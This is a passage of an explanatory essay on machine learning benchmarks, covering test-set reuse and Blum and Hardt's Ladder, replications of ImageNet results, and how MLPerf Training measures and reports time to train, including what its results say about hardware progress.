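where each named variable is 1 if the paper mentions that data and 0 if it does not. The other factors include the year, the field, the number of authors and the share of authors from companies. A coefficient *β* corresponds to exp(*β*) − 1 more citations, so the 0.701 for early papers that used only CIFAR-10 means 102% more. The comparison is with papers that used neither data set.

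| | Citations in papers, 2010–2014 | Citations in papers, 2015–2022 | Citations in patents, 2010–2014 | Citations in patents, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | +102% | +9% (not significant) | +197% | +47% (borderline) |
| ImageNet | +81% | +47% | +161% | +7% (not significant) |

CIFAR-10 lost its advantage in scientific citations around the time models passed human accuracy on it. ImageNet, which remained difficult for longer, kept its advantage. In patents the pattern was reversed, perhaps because companies valued a quick and cheap test.

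Souza and colleagues call the study primarily descriptive. A more serious limit on what it can show about open data is that every paper in the sample used some labeled data set. The regression therefore compares popular data with less popular data, rather than a field that has free data with one that lacks it. Ambitious researchers may also have picked the best-known data, which would raise the citation figures even if the data had no effect. The main analysis left out the 23 most-cited papers, including the one that introduced ResNet, but the results held up in robustness checks. The Canadian institute behind CIFAR-10 helped fund the work, and Geuna is a fellow there.

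### Why reusing a test set should fail

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 became influential because so many researchers used them, but statistical theory suggests that heavy use should make a test set unreliable. If thousands of models compete on the same images, some will score well by luck, and researchers will copy them. Scores then improve while performance on new images does not, which is called overfitting to the test set.

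How bad this gets depends on how people choose their models. Suppose first that researchers fix *k* models without looking at the test set, which contains *n* independent examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

P(at least one model's test error is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

A test error is "off" by its distance from the error the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For a single model, the chance of a large deviation shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, and the factor *k* adds up the chances for all the models. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

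*ε* = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*)

For the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, this margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. For ImageNet's 100,000 test images and a thousand models, it is 0.7 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

Researchers use the last score to decide what to try next, a practice statisticians call adaptive reuse. Each new model therefore depends on the test set, and the bound, which assumes models fixed in advance, no longer applies. A valid bound has to cover every model that someone might have submitted after every possible series of scores. With 10,000 images there are 10,001 possible scores, so there are 10,001 possibilities for the second model, about 100 million for the third and about 10³⁹⁶ for the hundredth. With that many possibilities,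 the formula gives a margin of 21 points after 100 rounds, compared with 2.0 points for 100 models fixed in advance.

That is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that comes close to it without any machine learning. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept submission is right slightly more than half the time on the scored questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 questions, a thousand random submissions should produce a final score of about 61%. On any other questions, the method would still get 50%.

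### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. It reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and a team's best error so far is 20%, a submission with 19.6% error gets the answer "20%", while one with 18.7% gets "19%".

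An error can fall by a full percentage point at most 100 times, so the participant learns nothing about the hidden labels from nearly all submissions. This sharply reduces the number of possible histories, which makes the bound useful again. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, far more slowly in *k* than the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack, which grows with the square root of *k*/*n*. Another version of the Ladder replaces the fixed margin with the standard error of the difference between the two submissions, which an improvement must exceed.

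Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The top ten rankings changed in only a few places, so honest participants would have lost very little. But the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so the Ladder had almost nothing to correct. The Ladder also works less well when people open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

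The Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild on leaderboards that do not use it. Blum and Hardt argue that researchers are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they consult the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. A field that publishes clear improvements and ignores small changes would get some of the same protection.

### New pictures, same ranking

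In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested existing models on rebuilt test sets, which offer a way to check how much overfitting had taken place. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The models kept their order, however, and each point gained on an old test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drops, because if researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old images, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder and the models handled harder images badly.

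Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a data set that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but otherwise differs as much as possible. They selected pictures from the web by their captions, and no one checked the labels. They trained well-known ImageNet models on it from scratch. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and that each improved on its predecessors by about as much. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the comparison covered six methods. Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But each method had been a notable advance, so the result is weaker evidence about entries that differ by a few tenths of a point.

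Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and ImageNot, addresses the puzzle in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay and in a book, *The Emerging Science of Benchmarks*. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning", Hardt writes. Under the rules of statistics, the test set should have been locked away, but practitioners put it on the internet. Hardt thinks this worked because benchmarks are useful for ranking models. The scores themselves rarely carry over to other data, even similar data.

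Rankings are more stable than scores partly because good models tend to fail on the same images. Suppose two models get 80% and 82% of 10,000 images right, with one right and the other wrong on only 600. A harder set of images lowers both scores but may not change the gap. The gap's standard error is also only about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.55 if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Blum and Hardt saw this in the Kaggle data, where the top 50 scores mostly rose and fell together when they split the test set in different ways.

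Label errors also harm a ranking less than one might expect. Hardt's group proved that when labelers are unreliable and the labeling budget is fixed, the best way to compare models is to collect only one label per picture and cover more pictures. The extra pictures improve the comparison more than cleaner labels would, although this would be a poor way to measure accuracy.

These arguments apply best when models are trained on the same data, as they were under the contest's original rules. Each language model is trained on different data, which may include the test itself.

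The ranking also has to hold for the intended task. According to Hardt's essay, models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image data, but there are exceptions. *LOVM* (2023) examined ways of choosing among models that handle both images and text. Ranking them by ImageNet score gives the same order for every task, but the true order changes between data sets, so the score missed differences that mattered to the choice.

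*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) tested how well networks judge how similar a distorted picture looks to the original, as people see it. As ImageNet accuracy rose, networks got better at this up to a point and then got worse, an example of extremal Goodhart. Shallow networks and those whose training had stopped early agreed best with human ratings.

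## How MLPerf Training times a training run

The ImageNet contest ranked models by accuracy, however long they took to train. By 2017 training had become slow and expensive, and companies were building new chips and software to speed it up. Most comparisons of these products measured processing speed, such as images per second, which does not measure the accuracy of the finished model. Researchers at Stanford University therefore organized DAWNBench, a contest that ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and measured how long each entry took to train a model to a set accuracy. The target for ImageNet was 93% under the top-5 rule. DAWNBench also recorded the cost of training on rented computers and the speed and cost of running the finished model.

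DAWNBench entrants could choose any model, software and hardware. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, report that the best ImageNet training time fell from under 30 minutes to under 3 minutes as more entries arrived. Some teams used progressive resizing, which starts training on small versions of the images and moves on to larger ones. Because entrants had so much freedom, a fast time could come from a better chip, model or training schedule, and it was hard to tell which.

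The organizers also checked the results by rerunning seven leading entries, most of them five times. Two entries, both of which used progressive resizing, reached the target in only 80% and 60% of their runs, so a single successful run was not a reliable result. The organizers then collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr to see whether entrants had tuned their models to the known images. The fast-trained models did about as well on the new photographs as an ordinary model, so training quickly had not made them less accurate.

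In May 2018 a group that included DAWNBench's organizers launched MLPerf, a broader benchmark with stricter rules. Its backers included Google, Intel, AMD and Baidu, along with researchers from Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and other universities. MLPerf published its first training results that December, for seven tasks ranging from image classification to playing Go.

### The SPEC precedent

The founders expected MLPerf to make machine learning systems faster, and their main evidence was SPEC, a processor benchmark that a group of computer companies introduced in 1988. According to the launch statement, published by MLCommons, the consortium that now runs MLPerf, SPEC helped accelerate computing, and processor performance then improved 1.6-fold a year for 15 years. That compounds to more than 1,000-fold.

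SPEC improved the measurements by timing full applications on machines from many manufacturers, which gave buyers a better guide and engineers a better target. *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative*, a June 2018 talk by Goyal, Narang and colleagues, lists the measures used before SPEC as counts of instructions per second, synthetic programs and toy programs such as Quicksort.

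The growth rate is much weaker evidence. Transistors shrank throughout those 15 years and designers adopted new processor architectures, so chips would have become much faster anyway. Single-processor gains also slowed after the early 2000s, when heat became a limit, even though the industry kept using SPEC. *Why MLPerf*, by Harvard MLPerf Research, a group that helped found MLPerf, puts the claim more carefully, saying that SPEC's adoption "corresponds to the golden age of innovation" in microprocessors.

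Some of the growth in SPEC scores also came from compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a chip. SPEC's first suite included matrix300, a short program that multiplied large matrices. Around 1991 companies began to process its code with a tool that split the matrices into blocks small enough for the processor's fast memory, and matrix300 ran at least five times as fast. SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so a fivefold gain on matrix300 raised the score by 17% (5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17) with no change in the other nine. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, describes an IBM machine whose compiler used special settings only for matrix300 and one other program.

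SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992, but the benchmark had given compiler writers a reason to perfect splitting matrices into blocks, a real advance that speeds up a lot of scientific software. The distortion came from the weight of one unusual program in the total. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, attributes the end of matrix300 to natural improvements in compilers, but adds that benchmarks in general degrade because of compiler writers' "frenzied efforts to crack them".

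In a 2024 case that is harder to defend, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had applied a transformation that relied on advance knowledge of one test program's code and data and was of little use elsewhere. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) quotes the notice SPEC attached to each affected result, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 such results. The gain was only a single-digit percentage, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. But Intel had removed the optimization from newer compiler versions before SPEC acted, so buyers had been comparing inflated scores for as long as those scores were current.

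SPEC's history is good evidence that a shared score directs engineers' effort, but it does not show how much faster processors became as a result. MLPerf's founders had reason to expect engineers to tune for MLPerf in the same way.

### Why processing speed misleads

Training software processes a batch of images, averages the corrections calculated from them, and adjusts the model's parameters once. Larger batches keep a chip busier, so it processes more images per second, but the model gets fewer adjustments in each epoch, or complete pass through the training data. Averaging over a larger batch makes each correction somewhat more accurate. Beyond a certain batch size, though, extra images improve the average only a little, and the model needs more epochs to reach the same accuracy.

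Mattson and colleagues give figures for ResNet-50, the network in MLPerf's image task. With batches of about 4,000 images it needed 64 epochs to reach the target, and with batches of about 16,000 it could need more than 80. The table combines these figures with invented processing speeds. The training set has 1.28 million images, so

training time = epochs × 1.28 million / images per second

| System | Batch | Images per second | Epochs | Time to train |
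|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 10,000 | 64 | 137 minutes |
| Same chips, larger batch | 16,000 | 12,000 | 80 | 142 minutes |
| Four times the chips | 16,000 | 36,000 | 80 | 47 minutes |

In the second row, the system processes 20% more images per second but finishes five minutes later. Companies use large batches anyway because each chip needs its own share of every batch, so a bigger machine needs a bigger batch. In the third row, throughput rises by a factor of 3.6, but training is only 2.9 times as fast because the system has to process a quarter more images. The increase can be much larger. For Flux.1, an image generator in a recent version of the suite, MLCommons' *Contributing* lists an average of 7.2 million training samples at a batch size of 512 and 15.3 million at 4,096.

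Coarser arithmetic causes a similar problem. A chip that stores numbers with fewer digits calculates faster, but the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs, and some models never become as accurate as they would with more digits. A short speed test would miss this, so MLPerf times the whole run. This measure is expensive and varies from run to run, but Mattson and colleagues called it the "least bad choice."

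### The model, the data and the target

Each MLPerf task comes with a reference implementation, a working but unoptimized program that defines the model and how to train it. In the closed division, which is meant for comparing hardware and software, entrants may rewrite the program for their own chips but must keep the mathematics equivalent. Without this rule, a company could look faster by choosing a model that needs less computation. At least five versions of ResNet-50 were in circulation before MLPerf picked one. The rule also excludes better designs from the closed division, such as a new network that needs half the arithmetic.

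Because vendors can rewrite the code, scores reflect the performance that expert engineers can get out of a machine. A customer running ordinary code may see quite different performance. LLNL's *Benchmark Overview* describes the US national laboratory's own test suite, which includes MLPerf's largest Llama task but normally forbids code changes in its baseline class.

The closed division also fixes the data, its preparation and the order in which the model sees it. Selecting only the most useful examples is a legitimate way to speed up training, but a team that does so has to enter the open division. Public data can make a task unrealistic. The first recommendation task used film ratings that fit in a computer's memory, unlike a large internet company's data. Engineers could therefore gain speed in ways that would not help with commercial data, and MLPerf replaced the task.

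The quality target rules out shortcuts that damage the model. For the image task, the model's first guess had to be right 74.9% of the time in the first round of the benchmark, and 75.9% from the second round on. MLCommons advises benchmark designers to choose a target close to the state of the art, just past the point where accuracy stops rising steeply. Before that point, accuracy varies too much from run to run. Well after it, accuracy rises so slowly that a trivial gain can take many extra epochs. Designers may also lower a target to limit the computation a task needs, usually aiming for about a week on one GPU.

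A model that can't improve past 75.9% gets the same credit as one that could have reached 80%. MLPerf therefore gives companies no reason to develop methods that start slowly but end with a better model, although many users would prefer these methods.

### What the clock includes

The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. Mattson and colleagues list three things that it leaves out:

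- Starting up the machine, because the time depends on how its administrators run it.
- Creating the model, including compiling the program, up to a limit of 20 minutes. Compiling takes a negligible share of a long commercial run but could dominate a short benchmark run.
- Converting the data to a convenient file format, since users do this once and then train many times.

Entrants could use each exclusion to hide work that belongs in the timed run, so the rules set limits. Entrants may not move image cropping or similar processing into the file conversion, and the 20-minute cap discourages compilers that search for hours for the fastest program. Companies also get no credit for faster startup, which matters more now that runs are so short. NVIDIA (2026) reported training on the DeepSeek-V3 task in 2.02 minutes, about a tenth of the compilation time that the original rules left uncounted.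 By contrast, *MLPerf HPC*, a related suite for scientific computing, includes the time taken to move data from shared storage to the machines, because scientific data sets can be enormous (*MLPerf HPC*, 2021).

The system also has to pause training to test the model, and the rules set how often. For a task based on GPT-3, MLCommons considered 14 tests per run, but a model that narrowly missed the target on one test would have had to train for another 7% of the run before the next. MLCommons chose 24 tests instead, which cut this extra training to 4% but raised the time spent testing to about 8% of the total. For an image generator, testing took so long that MLCommons excluded it from the timed period, so better ways to test that model would not improve a score.

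### Repeated runs

The random choices in training affect how long a run takes as well as the model's final score. An early MLPerf table of reference results lists five runs of a speech recognition task that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines those choices. The slowest run took about 55% longer than the fastest.

The original rules required five runs for vision tasks and ten for the others, so that companies couldn't report only their luckiest run. MLPerf discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If five runs take 20, 21, 22, 23 and 34 minutes, the result is 22 minutes. Requiring several runs also penalizes unreliable entries like those Coleman and colleagues found in DAWNBench.

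Averaging repeated runs protects least against random variation for the largest models, which are the most expensive to train repeatedly. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists a minimum of 40 runs for a medical imaging task but only 3 for GPT-3. Discarding the fastest and slowest of those three leaves only the median run. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the uncertainty after averaging at roughly 2.5% for imaging tasks and 5% for others, so a lead of 1% or 2% means little.

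Having to repeat runs also keeps out teams with little money. *AIBench Training* (2020), which introduced a rival suite, estimated that running all seven early MLPerf tasks five times would take more than 74 days on its authors' hardware. A university group with a promising idea may be unable to afford a valid entry, although it can enter a single task.

### Limits on tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Small changes to them can save a lot of time. In the closed division, MLPerf limits which ones entrants may change and what values they may use, so that a company cannot win simply by paying for a larger search. MLPerf updates the list as the field changes, but with a delay. LARS, a training method designed for very large batches, dates from 2017, but MLPerf did not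 allow it for the image task until the second round. Before then, a company that could use it well got no benefit from it in the closed division.

After everyone has submitted, a company may also borrow a competitor's hyperparameters and rerun its own system with no other changes. In the first two rounds, this improved several results, even when the two companies used different types of chips. Borrowing makes the comparison fairer and spreads useful knowledge within weeks, but it reduces the reward for finding better settings, because competitors can use them before the company that found them has published a result.

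MLCommons also checks for changes that reviewers might miss. It runs the reference program many times at three or more batch sizes and records how many epochs it needs to reach the target. An entry that needs significantly fewer has either been lucky or changed the training method. Results that converge too quickly may be adjusted. For example, if the reference needs 40 epochs and an entry reaches the target after 36 epochs in 36 minutes, its time becomes 40 minutes. Kanter, who directed MLCommons, said in 2021 that these reference points were added as the rules matured.

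This is the rule that most directly excludes progress in training methods. Learning more from each example is one of the best ways to make training cheaper, but the closed division treats it as a deviation to correct. An off-by-one error in the check's software could also lead it to reject or slow down valid entries at some batch sizes.

### Divisions and availability

The open division allows ideas that the closed division rules out. Entrants must use the same data and quality measure, but they can change the model, the training method and how they process the images. The founders wanted both divisions because a fast entry with an unfamiliar model might be, in the words of Goyal and colleagues, an "innovative algorithm or overfitting". Fixing the model limits overfitting and means hardware companies don't have to invent one. The open division was supposed to keep the closed one from stagnating,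 but in a 2020 slide Mattson and colleagues appealed for entries with "Open Division needs you!" Researchers later compared training algorithms with a separate benchmark, AlgoPerf.

MLPerf also dropped the founders' plan for a single score across all tasks. Mattson and colleagues explain that no set of weights would suit every user and that many companies enter only some of the tasks. Separate results also prevent one program from raising the total, as matrix300 did.

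MLPerf sorts entries into three categories by whether anyone else can get the system. An "available" system must have a price, at least one outside customer and software that its maker supports for general use. A "preview" system must qualify as available by the next round or the first round after 140 days, whichever is later. If it misses that deadline or performs worse than it did in preview, MLPerf marks the earlier result invalid. All other systems go in the third category, which covers research, development and internal use.

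The categories stop a company from presenting a laboratory prototype as a product. The company can still enter the prototype, but in a category where buyers are less likely to look. The categories offer little protection against software written for the test if the company sells that software, as Intel did with its compiler.

### Review by competitors

For about three weeks before publication, the companies inspect one another's code, and each must review at least one other entry. In the first week they file objections, citing the offending lines and the rule. A committee considers the objections in the second week, and in the third the companies fix their entries or withdraw them. The committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it fails, each company gets one vote, including on complaints about its own entry. A non-submitting official breaks ties, or a random number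 generator does if no official is able and willing.

MLPerf's rules describe this review by competitors as a "balance of interests" rather than an attempt to avoid conflicts of interest. Competitors have the expertise to recognize a disguised shortcut and a strong motive to report it, and few independent reviewers would have both. This is probably a better defense than SPEC had against Intel's compiler, since reviewers can inspect the benchmark code line by line, though they may not be able to inspect a vendor's supporting software.

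Companies that rely on secret methods may stay out because they would have to show competitors their code. Two thirds of the submitters can also vote to exclude an entry that they judge deceptive or "not of interest to the community", a phrase broad enough to cover an unfamiliar approach. Outsiders could not judge whether such a vote was fair, because the deliberations are confidential, decisions set no precedent, and MLCommons later deletes the private files.

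Once results are published, the code and logs are public, and any MLCommons member can challenge a result if fixing the violation would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint and can appoint an investigator with no stake in it. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated. The 5% threshold avoids disputes over trivial errors, but it also lets a 4% advantage from a violation stand, which can be enough to decide a close contest.

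MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also allow companies to compare an MLPerf result in advertising only with compatible MLPerf results. This stops a vendor from comparing its official score with a poor test it ran on a rival's machine, but it also prevents a newcomer from comparing its own careful measurements with official results.

### Who chooses the tests

A working group of MLCommons members writes the training rules and selects the models. The group tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. The chairs listed on MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Working Group* page in 2024 worked for Meta and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA is a leading entrant. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* that its platform was the only one with entries in all seven tasks.

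The choice of model can favor one company's machines, because some models need a lot of memory and others need fast links for constant communication. In 2025, a task based on Llama 3.1 8B replaced an older language model. AMD led the design of the new task and later entered results on it. It designed the task to run on a single server so that smaller entrants could take part, which is a sensible aim but also helps any company whose strength is single servers. The machines approved for running reference programs are three NVIDIA systems and one server with AMD chips.

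MLCommons' main safeguard is that an advisory board for each new subject area must approve the proposed model. Working groups are supposed to seek members who do not submit results, though some may use their own consensus instead. Excluding the companies that build these systems would probably produce worse tests, because they know which workloads matter and have engineers to write the programs.

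Rival companies have a reason to oppose a task that favors one of them, but not to add a measurement that would make them all look bad. DAWNBench ranked entries by cost, and the MLPerf founders' 2018 plan called for reporting every training time with either cost or power use. In MLPerf's first two rounds, companies had to state how many chips they used, but reporting a measure related to cost was optional. Mattson and colleagues give the practical reason that no single measure covers rented machines, purchased ones and prototypes. A company can therefore shorten its time by adding chips, and the buyer has to work out what the faster run would cost.

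## What MLPerf Training results say about the speed of progress

The first two rounds of MLPerf Training, in December 2018 and about six months later, used the same hardware, so any gain at a fixed machine size came from software or rule changes. Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries in each round and found that the second round's were 1.3 times as fast on average, even though three of the five tasks had a higher quality target in that round.

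The number of chips used for the fastest result also rose 5.5-fold over those six months. (The paper gives 5.5 as the average in its text but as the maximum in a caption.) Part of this growth came from the rule change that allowed the large-batch method LARS on the image task. The fastest times in every later round also reflect both better technology and bigger machines.

### Comparisons with Moore's law

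MLCommons usually compares its results with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kanter (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*, reported gains of 6.8 to 11 times since the first round. BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022) attributes little more than a doubling over that period to denser transistors, and the rest to software and the design of processors and computers. Kanter's slides show that over the first three rounds, new software alone made single machines up to 2.1 times as fast. In the same period, the largest entries came to use 4 to 64 times as much parallelism, depending on the task.

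In November 2023, MLCommons (2023) reported gains of up to 49 times over the first MLPerf Training results. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would give a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, over five years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Moore's law describes a single chip and the 49-fold figure does not separate faster chips from larger numbers of them. The same round included the first entries with more than 10,000 chips.

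Nobody can extend the 2018 series to the present, because none of the seven original models is still in the suite. The oldest task in v6.1, the November 2026 round, dates from 2024 and involves fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting the trained model to a narrower job). MLCommons replaced GPT-3 with the larger Llama 3.1 405B in June 2025 and had removed that model too by v6.1.

To extend its long-run chart to new tasks, MLCommons places each one on the Moore's law line at the date it joined the suite, according to a caption in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). The chart therefore shows how quickly each task has sped up since it joined, but it can't show total progress since 2018, because a new task starts on the line even if the old one was far ahead of it.

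Recently added tasks tend to improve fastest. In the June 2025 round, MLCommons (2025) reported that training had become 2.28 times faster in six months for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 2.10 times faster for the Llama 2 task, both on eight-chip systems, with smaller gains on older tasks. It concluded that the industry was prioritizing newer kinds of training. New chips are a likelier main cause of these speed-ups than tuning, since five of the twelve processor types in the round had gone on sale since the previous one. Engineers had also had less time to tune the newer tasks, which left more easy improvements to find, but when the Llama 2 task was only one round old, its best time had improved by a factor of just 1.26, according to Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training*.

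### Headline times divided by chip count

In November 2023 MLCommons announced that its GPT-3 task ran 2.8 times as fast as it had five months earlier, and Kanter told VentureBeat that progress was outpacing Moore's law. *Acing the Test*, an NVIDIA blog post by Salvator, reports that NVIDIA's record fell from 10.9 minutes to 3.9 while the number of H100 chips rose from 3,584 to 10,752. NVIDIA used three times as many chips to go 2.8 times as fast, so each chip contributed about 7% less than before.

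The table shows the same calculation for several other results. The last column is the speed-up divided by the increase in the number of chips, so a figure above 1 means performance per chip improved.

| Comparison | Minutes | Chips | Speed-up | Speed-up per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June to November 2023 | 10.9 → 3.9 | 3,584 → 10,752 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, November 2025 to June 2026 | 10 → 7.07 | 5,120 → 8,192 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
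| Flux.1, November 2025 to June 2026 | 12.5 → 17.1 | 1,152 → 512 | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two machine sizes, June 2026 | 5.54 → 2.02 | 2,048 → 8,192 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two machine sizes, November 2026 | 16 → 4.14 | 256 → 1,024 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, old and new chip, November 2026 | 8.03 → 4.14 | 1,024 → 1,024 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The Llama and Flux.1 rows compare the best times NVIDIA listed in November 2025 with those it listed the following June. The record for Llama 3.1 405B improved by 41% but took 60% more chips, so performance per chip fell. On Flux.1, the best time got worse because nobody entered as large a machine as before, but each chip did about 64% more work. Part of that gain came from a newer version of the chip and part from the smaller machine, which wastes less time on communication. A reader who followed only the fastest times would therefore have misjudged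 the direction of per-chip performance on both benchmarks.

Larger machines lose some efficiency to communication and bigger batches, which is why Kanter warns against comparing speed per chip between systems of 8 and 4,000 processors. A figure below 1 therefore does not mean that the technology got worse. Keeping 93% of the ideal gain with three times the chips was an engineering achievement, but the GPT-3 result mostly showed that NVIDIA could assemble and coordinate more chips than in June.

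Companies describe their scaling generously. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported the June 2026 DeepSeek-V3 times in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by the entrants, and called its scaling "near-linear". Doubling its machine from 2,048 chips to 4,096 made training 1.8 times as fast, and doubling it again to 8,192 made training another 1.5 times as fast. The 2.02-minute run used 46% more chip-time than the 5.54-minute run to train the same model.

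### What a new chip adds

The best-known results from v6.1 are for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest platform. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 chips cut DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about 4. Training was almost four times as fast with four times as many chips, so speed per chip fell by 3%. Both runs used the same type of chip in the same round, so the comparison is evidence of good scaling, not of progress over time.

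The last row of the table shows progress between generations, with the number of chips held constant. NVIDIA (2026) compared Vera Rubin with its predecessor, GB300, on DeepSeek-V3, using 1,024 chips each, and found that the new system took about half the time. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 2x" comes from this result, the largest gain among seven tasks. On the other six, the gain per chip ranged from 1.4 to 1.6 times, and the geometric mean of all seven is about 1.56. The other six comparisons used only 64 to 128 chips, so faster links between chips may account for some of the larger gain on DeepSeek-V3.

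Earlier generations of chips brought larger gains on some tasks. NVIDIA reported a gain of up to 3.1 times per chip from the A100 to the H100, and Salvator, in *Peak Training*, reported up to 2.2 times on language models from the H100 to Blackwell. The large gains came with new chips, while six months of software work on the H100 added at most 17%. All these figures are maximums and come from different tasks, so they do not establish that progress per chip is slowing.

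A gain per chip can still come partly from extra resources, such as power. When GB300 replaced GB200, NVIDIA reported training up to 1.6 times as fast and listed a higher power limit among the reasons. In the MLCommons collection, the benchmarking company Krai compares two other NVIDIA chips and finds that one took 30% to 35% longer but drew about 510 watts instead of 700, so the energy used per run was nearly the same. MLPerf Training has an optional power test, but Genkina notes in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that only Lenovo submitted a measurement in June 2025. Buyers can't tell from one entry how much more they will pay for electricity to get a faster time.

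Lower numerical precision also speeds up training. AMD reported a 3.5-fold gain on the Llama 2 task between June 2025 and June 2026, but it had moved both from its MI300X chip to the MI355X and from 8-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. The model still had to reach MLPerf's quality target, but a customer who bought the new chip and kept training in 8 bits would see a smaller gain.

The largest recent gain on unchanged hardware came from settings that the closed division restricts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack in 475 minutes, then entered two faster runs in the open division. Shortening the warm-up, an early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, cut the time to 158 minutes. Also reducing the batch size cut it to 50 minutes. This 9.5-fold gain is larger than the gain from any chip generation to the next.

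A company training a full model probably could not save as much, because a long warm-up takes up a large share of a short benchmark run but only a tiny share of a run that lasts weeks. The original batch size also suited machines with thousands of chips better than HPE's single rack. The result does show that time to train depends heavily on settings the rules hold fixed, and that a small machine can look much slower in the closed division than it needs to.

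### From benchmark runs to ordinary training

Mattson and colleagues believed companies had built much of the early improvement into their general software and passed it on to users. They gave no measurements, but later rounds offer some evidence. Salvator says NVIDIA's submission code is public and the company includes the optimizations in the software packages it distributes to developers. Microsoft's cloud service Azure ran the 2023 GPT-3 task on 10,752 chips and came within 2% of NVIDIA's own time. In June 2026, AMD's partners came within 6% of AMD's official results on two Llama tasks.

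These companies had expert staff and often worked directly with the chip maker. Krai describes an experience closer to an outsider's. For a June 2026 entry on Isambard AI, a British public supercomputer, it started from code NVIDIA had published a year earlier. The machine did not support two of the tools the code relied on, so Krai had to rewrite part of the code before tuning it. The published code saved Krai from starting from scratch but did not automatically reproduce NVIDIA's performance.

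Scaling efficiency also varies with the equipment. Cisco reported about 76% to 80% each time it doubled the number of chips on its Ethernet networks, while NVIDIA kept 97% through two doublings of Vera Rubin. The systems and models differed, so the network is not the only possible cause of the gap, but a buyer with an ordinary network can't count on 97%.

Cloud services have widened access to fast systems. MLCommons (2026) counted more than twice as many cloud systems in the June 2026 round as in the previous one, so customers can rent many of the tested configurations instead of building them. However, they may not get the published speed on a different model, because entrants tuned their software for the models in the suite.

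The best evidence that a technique has carried over is its use in a real training run. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, contributed to the company's June 2026 MLPerf results, and NVIDIA says it also used the format to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.) A method that worked only for a few minutes would have failed in a run of that size. This does not show that NVIDIA developed the format because of MLPerf, since cheaper pretraining was reason enough to develop it.

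A benchmark run is also far shorter than the job it represents. The 2023 GPT-3 task covered one billion tokens, and one machine finished it in 3.9 minutes. Salvator estimated that the same machine would need eight days for the full data set, nearly 3,000 times as long. Over days or months, chips fail and training has to restart from a saved copy, so reliability, which a run of a few minutes barely measures, can matter as much as speed.

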